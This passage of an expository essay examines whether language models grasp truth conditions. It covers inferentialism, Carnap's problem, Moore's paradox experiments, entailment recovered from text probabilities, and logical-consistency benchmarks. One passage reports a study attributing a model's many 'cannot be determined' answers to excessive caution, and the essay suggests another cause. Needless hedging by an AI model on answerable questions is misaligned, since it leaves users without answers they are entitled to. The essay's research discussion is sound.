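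The missing labels are weak evidence against the distinction, because a distinction can be real even if no text marks it. An inferentialist could instead say that only inferences that hold in every possible situation fix meaning. The inference from "this is a brown cow" to "this is brown" would then help fix meaning, but the inference to "this is dangerous" would not. But this answer uses truth in possible situations to decide which inferences count, so inferential role would no longer be an alternative to truth conditions.

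Brandom's version faces a further problem, which Millière and Buckner consider critical for models. A person who asserts that a shop is open is responsible for the claim and ought to withdraw it if they find the door locked. It is unclear whether statistical patterns learned from text can create such responsibilities or only imitate them. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people assess a model's outputs and draw conclusions from them, but the model does not keep score, in Brandom's sense, of anyone's commitments, including its own.

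In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that current models cannot assert anything. In the central cases, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires a kind of respect for what the other person wants from the conversation. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us, so language models, to whom we do not owe it, cannot have shown it. Defenders of machine assertion answer that an airport announcement informs travellers just as well when a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that people can learn from a device without the device telling them anything in the way a person does. Even if Almotahari is right, a model's sentences may still have truth conditions, as a recorded announcement does.

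Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in post-training. Human rankings can teach a model to behave as a responsible speaker would, but training an animal to follow rules does not make it answerable for breaking them. Part of the objection can be tested. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model denies something that its earlier answer committed it to. For instance, answering "Paris" to one question can rule out "Portugal" as the answer to a related one. The test must keep the context constant, because a claim about triangles in ordinary geometry does not commit anyone to the same claim in hyperbolic geometry.

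Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, ran a similar test on one answer by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. When the model was told to accept a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises, its reply was coherent and mentioned revising its view, but did not clearly withdraw anything. One answer is very little evidence, but the method would work just as well on thousands of answers.

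### Carnap's problem

Suppose a model gets every entailment right. Murzi and Topey argue in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?* that, for logical words, this mastery fixes truth conditions. On their view, someone who treats the right rules for "not" as valid thereby means *not* by it. Rudolf Carnap raised a serious problem for such views in 1943.

Call any way of labelling every sentence either true or false a valuation. A valuation respects an entailment unless it makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Normal valuations also follow the truth tables, so that "not p" is true exactly when p is false, and "p or q" is true exactly when at least one of its parts is. Carnap showed that a valuation can respect every entailment of classical logic without following the truth tables. Paseau (2019), in *Inferentialism and Meaning Underdetermination*, gives a short proof:

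1. Label every logical truth "true" and every other sentence "false".
2. If some premises are all logical truths, anything they entail is a logical truth too. The valuation therefore respects every entailment.
3. Let p be "Ada is a pilot". Neither p nor "not p" is a logical truth, so both are labelled "false".
4. "p or not p" is a logical truth, so it is labelled "true" although both its parts are labelled "false".

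A valuation that makes every sentence true respects every entailment, since it never makes a conclusion false. Among "and", "or", "not" and "if", only "and" has its usual truth table fixed by entailments. "p and q" entails each conjunct, and the conjuncts together entail it, so it is true exactly when both conjuncts are true.

In the fragment about Ada and Ben, Carnap's valuation amounts to using "true" to mean "true in all sixteen situations". Ordinary caution has the same structure, since a sensible person accepts that the number of passengers leaving Lyon was either even or not even without accepting either half. Paseau imagines someone so cautious that she accepts only logical truths, and he finds nothing wrong with her inferences. A model might likewise call a sentence "true" only if its training text had settled the matter. A test that recorded only which conclusions the model accepted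 from which premises would not reveal this.

Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt proposed adding rules for denial. In Rumfitt's system, answering "no" to "Is it the case that p?" is a separate move from asserting "not p", and it is correct if p is not true. From "no" to p, one may infer "yes" to "not p". From "no" to p and "no" to q, one may infer "no" to "p or q". Carnap's valuation breaks both rules because it makes p and "not p" untrue, so "no" is correct for each. By the rule for "not", "yes" to "not p" should then be correct, but "not p" is untrue. By the rule for "or", "no" to "p or not p" should be correct, but the valuation makes that sentence true. The valuation that makes everything true also fails, because "yes" to p should license "no" to "not p", which is incorrect if "not p" is true.

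This repair depends on "no" being correct whenever a sentence is not true. If "yes" meant "settled as true" and "no" meant "settled as false", all of Rumfitt's rules would still hold, but neither answer would be correct for the sentence about Lyon. A test of a model therefore has to collect rejections as well as entailments, and distinguish "no" from "I can't tell". It should also include situations that the prompt describes completely. Once the prompt states all four facts about Ada and Ben, nothing is unsettled, so the model should accept either a sentence or its negation, but not both.

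Logicians have found other solutions. Carnap's own, as *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014) explains, was to add two kinds of rules. Rules for refutation exclude the valuation that makes everything true, and rules with alternative conclusions exclude the one that makes "p or not p" true although both its parts are false. Murzi and Topey keep the ordinary rules but require each rule to work within each valuation taken on its own. One rule says that if q follows from p, then "if p then q" follows without premises. Let q be "Ben is a pilot". Carnap's valuation makes p false, so the step from p to q holds in it, but it also makes "if p then q" false, which breaks the rule. Tong and Westerståhl (2022), in *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic*, prove that the problem does not arise for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a law.

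Words like "every" are harder. Carnap described a deviant reading on which, in the fragment, "everyone is a pilot" means that everyone is a pilot and Ben is a swimmer. Murzi and Topey say that this reading fits the kind of rules common in Carnap's time. They exclude it with stricter rules that must stay valid when the language gains new words. The deviant reading would be exposed if a model labeled the sentence false in a situation where both people are pilots but Ben cannot swim.

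### Swapping the pilots and the swimmers

Even if these repairs work, they determine the meanings of only the logical words. Asher and colleagues observe that two sentences have the same entailments exactly when they are true in the same models, which are formal representations of situations. Entailments can therefore show that two sentences share a truth condition, but not which condition it is.

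Suppose "pilot" meant swimmer and "swimmer" meant pilot. "Ada is a pilot and every pilot is a swimmer" would then mean that Ada swims and everyone who swims is a pilot. It would still entail "Ada is a swimmer", which would now mean that Ada is a pilot. Every other entailment in the fragment would also still hold, because the fragment's rules treat the two predicates alike. But "Ada is a pilot" would be true when Ada swims, so its truth condition would have changed.

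Describing the situation in the prompt does not help here. If "pilot" meant swimmer for the model, it would mean swimmer in both the description and the question, so the correct answers would stay the same. One picture of a pilot who cannot swim would be more informative, if the model could connect the picture to the word.

In a full language, "pilot" and "swimmer" do not have symmetrical roles. Pilots have licences and aircraft, so anyone who swaps the two words must also reinterpret "licence", "aircraft" and all the words connected with them. Piantadosi and Hill think that having the right relations between concepts lets you work out what the concepts refer to. They cite programs that match words across languages using only the relations between words within each language. This would be hard if many words had interchangeable roles, so the programs are good evidence that real vocabularies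 have few symmetries, but they match words only with other words. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which a few examples were enough for language models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, to align their structure with the real one. Needing so few examples suggests that the relations mostly, but not entirely, determine what the concepts refer to.

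Block's requirement about sensing and acting would supply the rest. Brandom's preferred theory also takes into account the circumstances in which people properly use a sentence, which can include perception. Arai and Tsugawa say that a model trained only on text fits a more extreme theory that leaves perception out, while a model that also processes images could fit Brandom's own. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even inferentialism needs some connection with the world, such as the step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat".

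Quine and Hilary Putnam described a reinterpretation that is much harder to detect. In this example, Ada and Ben are each other's counterparts. Each name stands for the counterpart of the person it usually names, and each predicate applies to a person if it usually applies to that person's counterpart. "Ada" now names Ben, and "is a pilot" applies to Ben if Ada is a pilot. So "Ada is a pilot" is true if Ada is a pilot, just as before.

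Suppose that Ada is a pilot, Ben is not, and neither of them swims:

| Interpretation | "Ada" names | "is a pilot" applies to | "Ada is a pilot" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Ada | Ada | true |
| Predicates swapped | Ada | nobody | false |
| People permuted | Ben | Ben | true |

Swapping the predicates preserves entailments but changes truth conditions. Permuting the people changes what the words refer to, but every whole sentence keeps its truth condition across all sixteen situations. A picture of Ada in a cockpit would not distinguish the usual interpretation from the permuted one, because the same sentences are true of it on both. If the standard for a model concerns only the truth conditions of whole sentences, permutations don't matter. If the standard also requires "Ada" to refer to Ada, something else, such as a causal history, has to rule them out. The same problem arises for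 people's sentences, so it gives no special reason to doubt models.

### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence has an ordinary truth condition, which holds whenever it is raining and the speaker does not believe it. Saying the same of someone else is not odd. On Brandom's view, the sentence is absurd because the speaker takes on a commitment in the first half and disowns it in the second. Someone who had mastered both truth conditions and assertion would judge that the sentence could be true but that nobody can properly assert it.

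*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of the paradox on language models. The test covered four Qwen3.5 models (4 to 35 billion parameters), four K2-Horizon models (3.7 to 36 billion), three Gemma 4 models (12 to 31 billion), and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. Each model answered with its reasoning mode off and on. Stronger current models may behave differently.

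The test used 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed". Each was given a coherent ending ("but that's okay"), a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). In the prompt, someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and the model had to answer whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean ones less often and contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. The only exception was Haiku with reasoning on. Reasoning made every family of models accept fewer Moorean sentences, but K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

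Philosophers have written a lot about this paradox, so the models could have memorised its usual wording. Zheng and colleagues tried paraphrases and extra clauses, and no model family accepted these versions more often than the original. They also kept the words the same but had Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, as her teacher had asked, and add "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the coherent sentence. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the words, as well as to the words.

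In a second experiment, each model considered twelve cases that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. It judged whether each sentence was true in each case, how likely Robin was to say it, and which case she was probably in if she did say it. With reasoning on, the fairly small 4-billion-parameter Qwen model distinguished whether a sentence was true from whether a speaker could properly say it. It counted the Moorean sentence as true in exactly the seven cases where the statement was true and Robin did not believe it. One of these was Moore's classic case, in which Robin has no evidence and no opinion. In that case, the model gave the Moorean sentence only 3% of its ratings for what she would say, and gave 89% to "I don't know".

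Most of the models expected Robin to assert what she believed, even against her evidence. If she had evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but could not bring herself to believe it, they expected her to say it was not safe. But they did not apply this expectation consistently when interpreting what she said. With reasoning on, the model families traced the Moorean sentence to 27% to 58% of the cases in which, by their own ratings, Robin would not have said it. Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 written reasoning traces. When the prompt gave no context, the models rejected the sentence by appealing to a known rule in 70% of the traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

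The traces support this conclusion only weakly. They may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and one of the rules Zheng and colleagues counted, that sincere assertion implies belief, is itself a requirement on speakers. The mismatch between the two sets of ratings is better evidence, although Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with people, who might be inconsistent too. All the questions were also about Robin, whereas Brandom's standard concerns the speaker's own commitments. A more direct test would have a model assert something itself, then check whether it later denied believing it or rejected something that followed from it.

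## Can entailment be read off the probabilities a model gives to text?

Researchers can look for entailment in a language model without prompting it, by comparing the probabilities it gives to different texts. "I have two cats. I don't have a cat" should have a low probability, since people avoid contradicting themselves. "I have two cats. I have a cat" should also have a low probability, since the first sentence entails the second and writers seldom repeat what they have just told readers. "I have two cats. One is orange" is much more natural. If writers try to be truthful and informative, then which sentences occur together depends partly on which sentences entail others, and a good enough predictor of text would have to learn this pattern. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen worked out in 2022 how to calculate entailment from the probabilities of texts, and *Can You Learn Semantics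 Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the cat example from their theory.

### Writers who say only true things

The theory starts with a crude model of a writer, called a "uniformly truthful speaker". The writer knows what situation they are in and picks each sentence at random from all those that are true there. Every true sentence is equally likely, whatever the writer has already written. One option is an end mark, which counts as true in every situation and finishes the text.

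Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, and p(xx) the probability that it begins with x twice. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's first theorem is that x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). The proof is short:

1. Take a situation in which n sentences are true, counting the end mark. The writer picks each true sentence with probability 1/n and never picks a false one.
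2. In that situation, the probability of x followed by y is 1/n × 1/n if both are true, and 0 otherwise. The probability of x followed by x is 1/n × 1/n if x is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. These two probabilities differ only if x is true and y is false. In that case x can follow x, but y cannot.
4. To get p(xx) and p(xy), average over all situations, weighting each by how likely it is. The difference p(xx) − p(xy) then comes entirely from situations where x is true and y is false, and each of them makes it larger.
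5. So the difference is zero only if there are no such situations, which is what it means for x to entail y. (Situations with zero probability don't count.)

Suppose John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, each with equal probability. Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". The writer can use only these two sentences and the end mark.

| John's cats | Options for the writer | x then y | x then x | y then x | y then y |
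|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | end mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | y, end mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | x, y, end mark | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | x, y, end mark | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Average | | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 17/144 |

Since p(xy) = p(xx), having at least two cats (x) entails having at least one (y). But p(yx) is 8/144 and p(yy) is 17/144, so having at least one cat does not entail having at least two. These two probabilities differ only because of the situation where John has exactly one cat, which makes y true and x false.

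The theorem depends on exact equality, which makes rare exceptions a problem. If John had only a one-in-a-million chance of having exactly one cat, p(yy) and p(yx) would differ by one in four million. Any realistic estimate of the probabilities would miss this difference, and y would appear to entail x. The method is therefore likely to misclassify nearly certain inferences as entailments.

### Writers who weigh information against length

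Unlike real writers, a uniformly truthful writer is as likely to repeat a sentence as to add a new one. The second theorem is about "Gricean speakers", named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation try to give enough information without saying too much. In a given situation, the probability that such a speaker says y after x rises with the information y adds and falls with the effort of saying y, which is greater for longer sentences. A sentence adds no information if the reader could already infer it, and a false sentence counts as negative information.

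Long sentences are now rare even when they are informative, so a test for entailment has to cancel out the effect of length. The test uses this equation:

p(xy) / p(x end) = p(yy) / p(y end)

The left side compares the probability of continuing with y after x to the probability of stopping there. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has just said y and might repeat it. The effort of saying y and the effort of stopping are the same on both sides. Repeating y adds no information. If x entails y, saying y after x adds none either, so the two sides are equal.

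The original theorem also stated that the two sides are equal only if x entails y. Merrill and colleagues report, as a later correction, that they can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x. The speaker is more likely to say y when it is true and informative and less likely when it is false, and these two effects can cancel on average.

Human writers are more complicated than either kind of speaker. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result, that some calculation on the probabilities recovers entailment as long as any difference in what entails what would change the probability of at least one text. But the proof does not specify the calculation, which might be one that no computer could carry out. Even recovering every entailment would not determine truth conditions, as the example of swapping the pilots and the swimmers showed.

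These theorems assume exact probabilities. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how many sentences by Gricean speakers one would have to count to get within a factor of about 2.7 of the exact probabilities, nine times out of ten. Four-word sentences would take about 10^10 training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 learned from. Each extra word multiplies the number by 21, so ten-word sentences would take about 10^17, or ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. Even this accuracy might not be enough, because p(yy) is only about 2.1 times p(yx) in the cats example, and an error of a factor of 2.7 could hide that difference.

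A language model can generalise to sentences it has never seen, so it may need much less text than counting does. In a simulation with three situations and seven possible sentences, a simple model that predicted each sentence from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. But ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore doubted that the test would work on real models.

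### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues tried it on the smallest and largest public versions of six model families: GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters), OPT (125 million and 66 billion), Llama 1 (7 and 65 billion), Vicuna (7 and 13 billion), and Llama 2 and its chat version (7 and 70 billion each). These models are now old, and the results may not hold for the strongest current ones. The theory also fits chat models less well, because post-training changes the probabilities they learned from human text.

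They scored each pair of sentences by taking the logarithm of each side of the equation and subtracting the right from the left. An entailed sentence should score about zero, and one that adds something new should score higher. They then measured how often the score distinguished a randomly chosen entailed pair from a randomly chosen non-entailed pair, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

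The main data were four broad collections of labelled sentence pairs: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). The scores were far from perfect at identifying entailment, but they did well above chance and better than a baseline based on length. Entailed sentences tended to score higher than the others, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. The results were similar when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictions, so the reversal was not just due to contradictions scoring low. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed the reversed pattern more strongly. In Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with saved copies from different stages of training, the pattern strengthened sharply after about a billion tokens.

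Merrill and colleagues also built simple pairs to test particular constructions, and here the direction varied:

| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | as predicted |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | mostly as predicted |
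| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | reversed |
| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | reversed |

Some of these reversals are weak evidence that the models track entailment. "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence, so a model that only avoided contradictions would also prefer "some". "Liam baked Noah" is odd whatever comes before it. The right side of the equation should cancel out this oddness, but Merrill and colleagues point out that these models tend to copy earlier text, so they may overestimate how likely a sentence is to be repeated. The passives are more interesting because both continuations use a name from the first sentence, but Mia is also the last person mentioned there. Changing which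 name comes last without changing who saw whom would help separate these explanations.

### Why the direction reversed

One possibility is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers. They used two automatic classifiers to find cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth, and removed mistakes by hand. The proportion of such cases ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news articles. On fairly cautious assumptions, Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

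Writers might repeat things in case readers miss them the first time. If so, the test should work in the theory's original direction when the first sentence appears several times, because by then no reader would have missed it. But when Merrill and colleagues repeated the sentence five times, the reversed test worked even better. Adding blank spaces instead improved the reversed test almost as much, so the improvement probably came from giving the model more computation steps.

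Merrill and colleagues preferred an account based on conclusions. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so writers may be more willing to state the conclusion after it. If so, irrelevant sentences before the conclusion should weaken the effect. For example, "Olivia lives in Paris" makes "Olivia lives in France" easy to process, but less so if a sentence about James living in Tokyo comes between them. The scores of the largest models fell as predicted, while those of smaller models were inconsistent. The account is incomplete, because it does not quantify how much easier a conclusion becomes or fully explain the constructions that followed the original theory. Merrill and colleagues also allow that the models may simply misestimate the probabilities.

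The reversed direction is less surprising given the first theorem. A uniformly truthful writer repeats y as often as they stop after it, so the right side of the equation is 1. The left side is 1 if x entails y and less than 1 otherwise. Entailed pairs therefore get the highest possible score, zero, whereas going from "at least one cat" to "at least two" scores about −0.75. Real text may be closer to this pattern because, once a writer has said x, anything x entails is safe to say, while other sentences might be false. Writers surely don't pick truths at random, but the pressure to stay consistent could matter more than the pressure to avoid redundancy. Staying on topic would have a similar effect, because a sentence that follows from another is usually about the same thing. Comparing entailed sentences with unentailed ones that share just as many words with the first sentence would help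 rule out topic as the explanation.

### Limits on learning meaning from text

In the first theorem, the learner has exact probabilities, which contain an unlimited amount of information. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studied what a learner could do with a finite number of clues. Programmers often include checks in their code, such as "assert x == 3", and usually expect them to pass. Someone who never sees the code run can still learn something about its meaning from these checks, much as they might learn something about English from true sentences.

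In their model, the learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given piece of text, and the answer is always correct. The learner must turn each expression into a representation using only finitely many queries. The representations must be enough to determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's representation. "2+2" and "3+1" get the same position, because the first string equal to one is also the first equal to the other. A similar method works for entailment.

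Entailment cannot always be read off a model's probabilities if the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages, each with a hidden number M that may be infinite. A program can check whether a number n is less than M. Suppose a learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000 and the check has always come out true. If M is infinite, the check is equivalent to "true", but if M is 1,001, it is not. However many values the learner asks about, it cannot rule out a larger finite M.

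The result depends on a strict requirement that the learner never make a mistake, however large n is. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by asking a few well-chosen questions that repeatedly halve the range in which M could lie. The proof also doesn't show that the problem comes from a lack of contact with the world, because someone who could run the programs would also see only finitely many results and would face the same uncertainty about M. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit to apply.

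Merrill and colleagues also consider text by many authors with different beliefs. If the learner finds out only that some author accepts two expressions as equal, it cannot tell whether all the others do, so even unlimited questions may not settle which expressions are equivalent. They suggest that this may be a natural way to view the text that language models learn from. But a language model also learns how often people write things. The first theorem relies on those frequencies, and it holds even though its writers are in different situations.

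Asher and colleagues give a second proof that models cannot learn "every", which does not rely on long strings being improbable. It assumes that the model starts with no preference among hypotheses and learns only from strings up to some length. Suppose the model has seen lists of up to a hundred objects. "Every object is blue" fits these lists, but so do "the first hundred objects are blue" and many other rules that differ only for longer lists. If nothing favours one of these rules over another, the model has not learned "every". Asher and colleagues extend the proof to any concept that no fixed initial part of an infinite list can settle, such as "some object is blue", since a blue object could still turn up later.

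A person with no preference among hypotheses could not learn "every" from finite examples either. Real networks, however, are biased toward some hypotheses. For instance, a transformer applies the same weights to each item on a list, which may favour rules that treat all the items alike. Asher and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether their results hold under other assumptions about learning, and they recommend building knowledge of linguistic structure into models.

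Their experiments are only loosely connected to the proof. BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, was asked whether everything was a certain colour. It answered correctly in five examples where two objects matched, but failed in all five where they did not. RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters, was right about all nine lists of matching objects but only 4 of 53 lists with an exception. A bias towards answering "yes" could explain mistakes about two objects, but a limit on learning about infinite lists cannot. They also report that in January 2023 ChatGPT, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, said that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for fifteen hearts. They call this evidence anecdotal.

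### Having the information and using it

If a calculation recovered entailment perfectly from a current model's probabilities, it would show only that the probabilities contain the information. A table of sentence frequencies from a large enough body of text could pass the same test, although a table makes no judgments about entailment. In both cases, the researcher does the calculation, and the model might never do anything like it when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

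*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether models use what a text says. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with fewer than 400 million parameters, answered questions about short texts, first with the full text and then with the passage that supported the answer deleted. Given a story about Cotton, a kitten who shared her barn with other animals, XLNet correctly answered that Cotton did not live alone, but it gave the same answer after the relevant passage was deleted. The models made this error in about half of all cases. Training them on altered texts reduced the rate to about 6%, but they still had difficulty with passages changed to support the opposite answer.

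A model might guess that a kitten in a barn has company, so giving the same answer without the passage does not prove that it ignored the passage when it was there. Changing the passage to say that Cotton lived alone is a better test, because that guess would then be wrong. Researchers could combine this with the probability test by changing a sentence so that it no longer entails another, then checking whether both the score and the model's answer change. If only the score changed, the model would have information about entailment that it was not using to answer.

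## Which patterns of answers would count as evidence?

Researchers can also ask a model whether sentences are true. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model has grasped a truth condition, but answers about several related sentences are more informative, since a simple strategy that works on one kind of sentence usually fails on another.

### Paraphrase and negation

The simplest test uses two sentences with the same truth condition, such as "Marie Curie discovered polonium" and "Polonium was discovered by Marie Curie". A model passes if it gives both the same verdict. This detects a model that recognises a fact only in its familiar wording. The test doesn't require the model to continue both sentences in the same way. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare "2/3 of the population will be saved" with "1/3 of the population will die". These have the same truth condition if everyone who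 isn't saved dies, but people would continue the conversation quite differently after each, and a model may too.

A model that answers "true" to everything scores 100% on a test of whether paraphrases get the same verdict, but 0% on a test of whether a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues in which Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

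A model's consistency also needs to be compared with the level that independent errors would produce. Suppose a model judges each sentence correctly with probability a, and its errors on two sentences are independent. The two verdicts are consistent if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)², or 82% at 90% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and 82% consistency could therefore be judging each sentence separately, and only higher consistency suggests that one representation underlies both answers.

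Consistency can also be higher than the formula predicts simply because some questions are easier for the model than others. Suppose a model always answers correctly about half the facts in a test and guesses at random about the rest. Its accuracy is 75%, for which the formula predicts 62.5% consistency. Its actual consistency is 75%, because its answers always agree about the first half of the facts and agree half the time about the others. Researchers could allow for this by measuring consistency on the questions where the model seems to be guessing. A shared representation should make those guesses agree too.

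Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used 350 families of five questions each. One family starts by asking whether cats are mammals, and its variants include "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so the baseline for independent errors is a⁵, or 59% at 90% accuracy. The models were commercial ones of undisclosed size, which stronger models have since overtaken:

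| Model | Original question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The accuracy column covers only the easiest wording, so it exaggerates the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy and its consistency. The model's scores on the different rewordings imply that it answered about 90% of all the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all five answers right in about 60% of families, which is what Gu and Chen found. The same calculation gives about 93% for o4-mini, which got 96.9%.

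Asking GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step barely helped, but turning on its built-in reasoning mode raised its family score to 85.4%. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about quantifiers from 92% to 20%. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong. They attribute them to excessive caution, but another possible cause is the meaning of "every". In the fragment about Ada and Ben, "every pilot is a swimmer" is true when there are no pilots, so it does not entail that some pilot is a swimmer. A model that followed this rule would be right to answer "cannot be determined" when asked to infer "some" from "every". Test designers therefore have to specify which truth conditions they are scoring against.

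Models also have trouble with negation in open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. Six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 71%. When models did change their answers, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city. These results are weaker evidence than contradictory verdicts would be, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might assume that "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid".

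### "And", "or" and "if"

A model that used "true" to mean false and "false" to mean true would pass both tests, because it would still give paraphrases the same verdict and a sentence and its negation opposite verdicts. Compound sentences would reveal the inversion. A model should call "p and q" true exactly when it calls both parts true, and "p or q" true exactly when it calls at least one part true. The inverted model would call "Paris is in France" "false" and "Paris is in Spain" "true". It would call "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" "true", because the whole sentence is false, and so would in effect treat "and" as "or".

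Testing "if" requires more care, because semanticists disagree about what "if p then q" means when p is false. They agree that it is not true when p is true and q is false, so a fair test can require that a model never accept both "if p then q" and p while rejecting q.

A model can pass these tests with any set of verdicts on simple sentences, however wrong, as long as it combines them correctly. Software outside the model can also combine them. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes BeliefBank, a system that stores a model's answers and uses a constraint solver to flip those that conflict with the others. If the combined system gives consistent answers, the consistency may come from the solver.

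### Entailments that change direction

"Ada owns a red car" entails "Ada owns a car". Negating both sentences reverses the entailment, so "Ada does not own a car" entails "Ada does not own a red car". To pass this test, a model must accept the valid inference in each pair and reject its converse. A model that accepts any conclusion made by deleting words from the premise would get the first pair right and the second pair wrong.

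A slightly better shortcut is to reverse the direction whenever "not" appears. This fails when a second negation restores the original direction. It also fails with "every", which reverses entailments in one position without any negative word. "Every car is insured" entails "every red car is insured", but "every pilot owns a red car" entails "every pilot owns a car". A model that handles all these cases is responding to where words appear in the sentence as well as which words appear.

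Gu and Chen tested a related reversal, in which "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini scored 72% on these rewordings without its reasoning mode and 94.5% with it. The other models scored between 93% and 99%.

### Clauses under "knows", "believes" and "possibly"

A model might ignore the outer part of a sentence like "Ada believes that Ben is a pilot" and judge only whether Ben is a pilot. To catch this, a test needs cases where the truth value of the inner clause, p, does not settle the truth value of the whole:

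| Sentence | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ada knows that p | may or may not be true | not true |
| Ada believes that p | may or may not be true | may or may not be true |
| It is possible that p | true | may or may not be true |

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of such sentences. It has 13,000 questions built from 1,000 statements, half of them true and half altered to be false. The version published in 2025 covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 on were about equally good at verifying true statements (91.1%) and false ones (91.5%). Older models scored 84.8% on true statements and 71.5% on false ones, which suggests a bias towards "true".

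When a user said "I believe that p" and asked "Do I believe that p?", the models did much worse if p was false. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when p was true to 64.4% when it was false, while DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are now old. Most of the models tested also failed to point out that nobody can know something false.

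In these results, the models were probably correcting the user instead of answering the question, not ignoring "believe" and judging the inner clause. The newer models were right about 95% of false beliefs when the believer was someone else, such as Mary, compared with 62.6% when it was the user. "Believe" means the same in both cases, so a model that had the wrong truth condition for it should fail on Mary's beliefs too.

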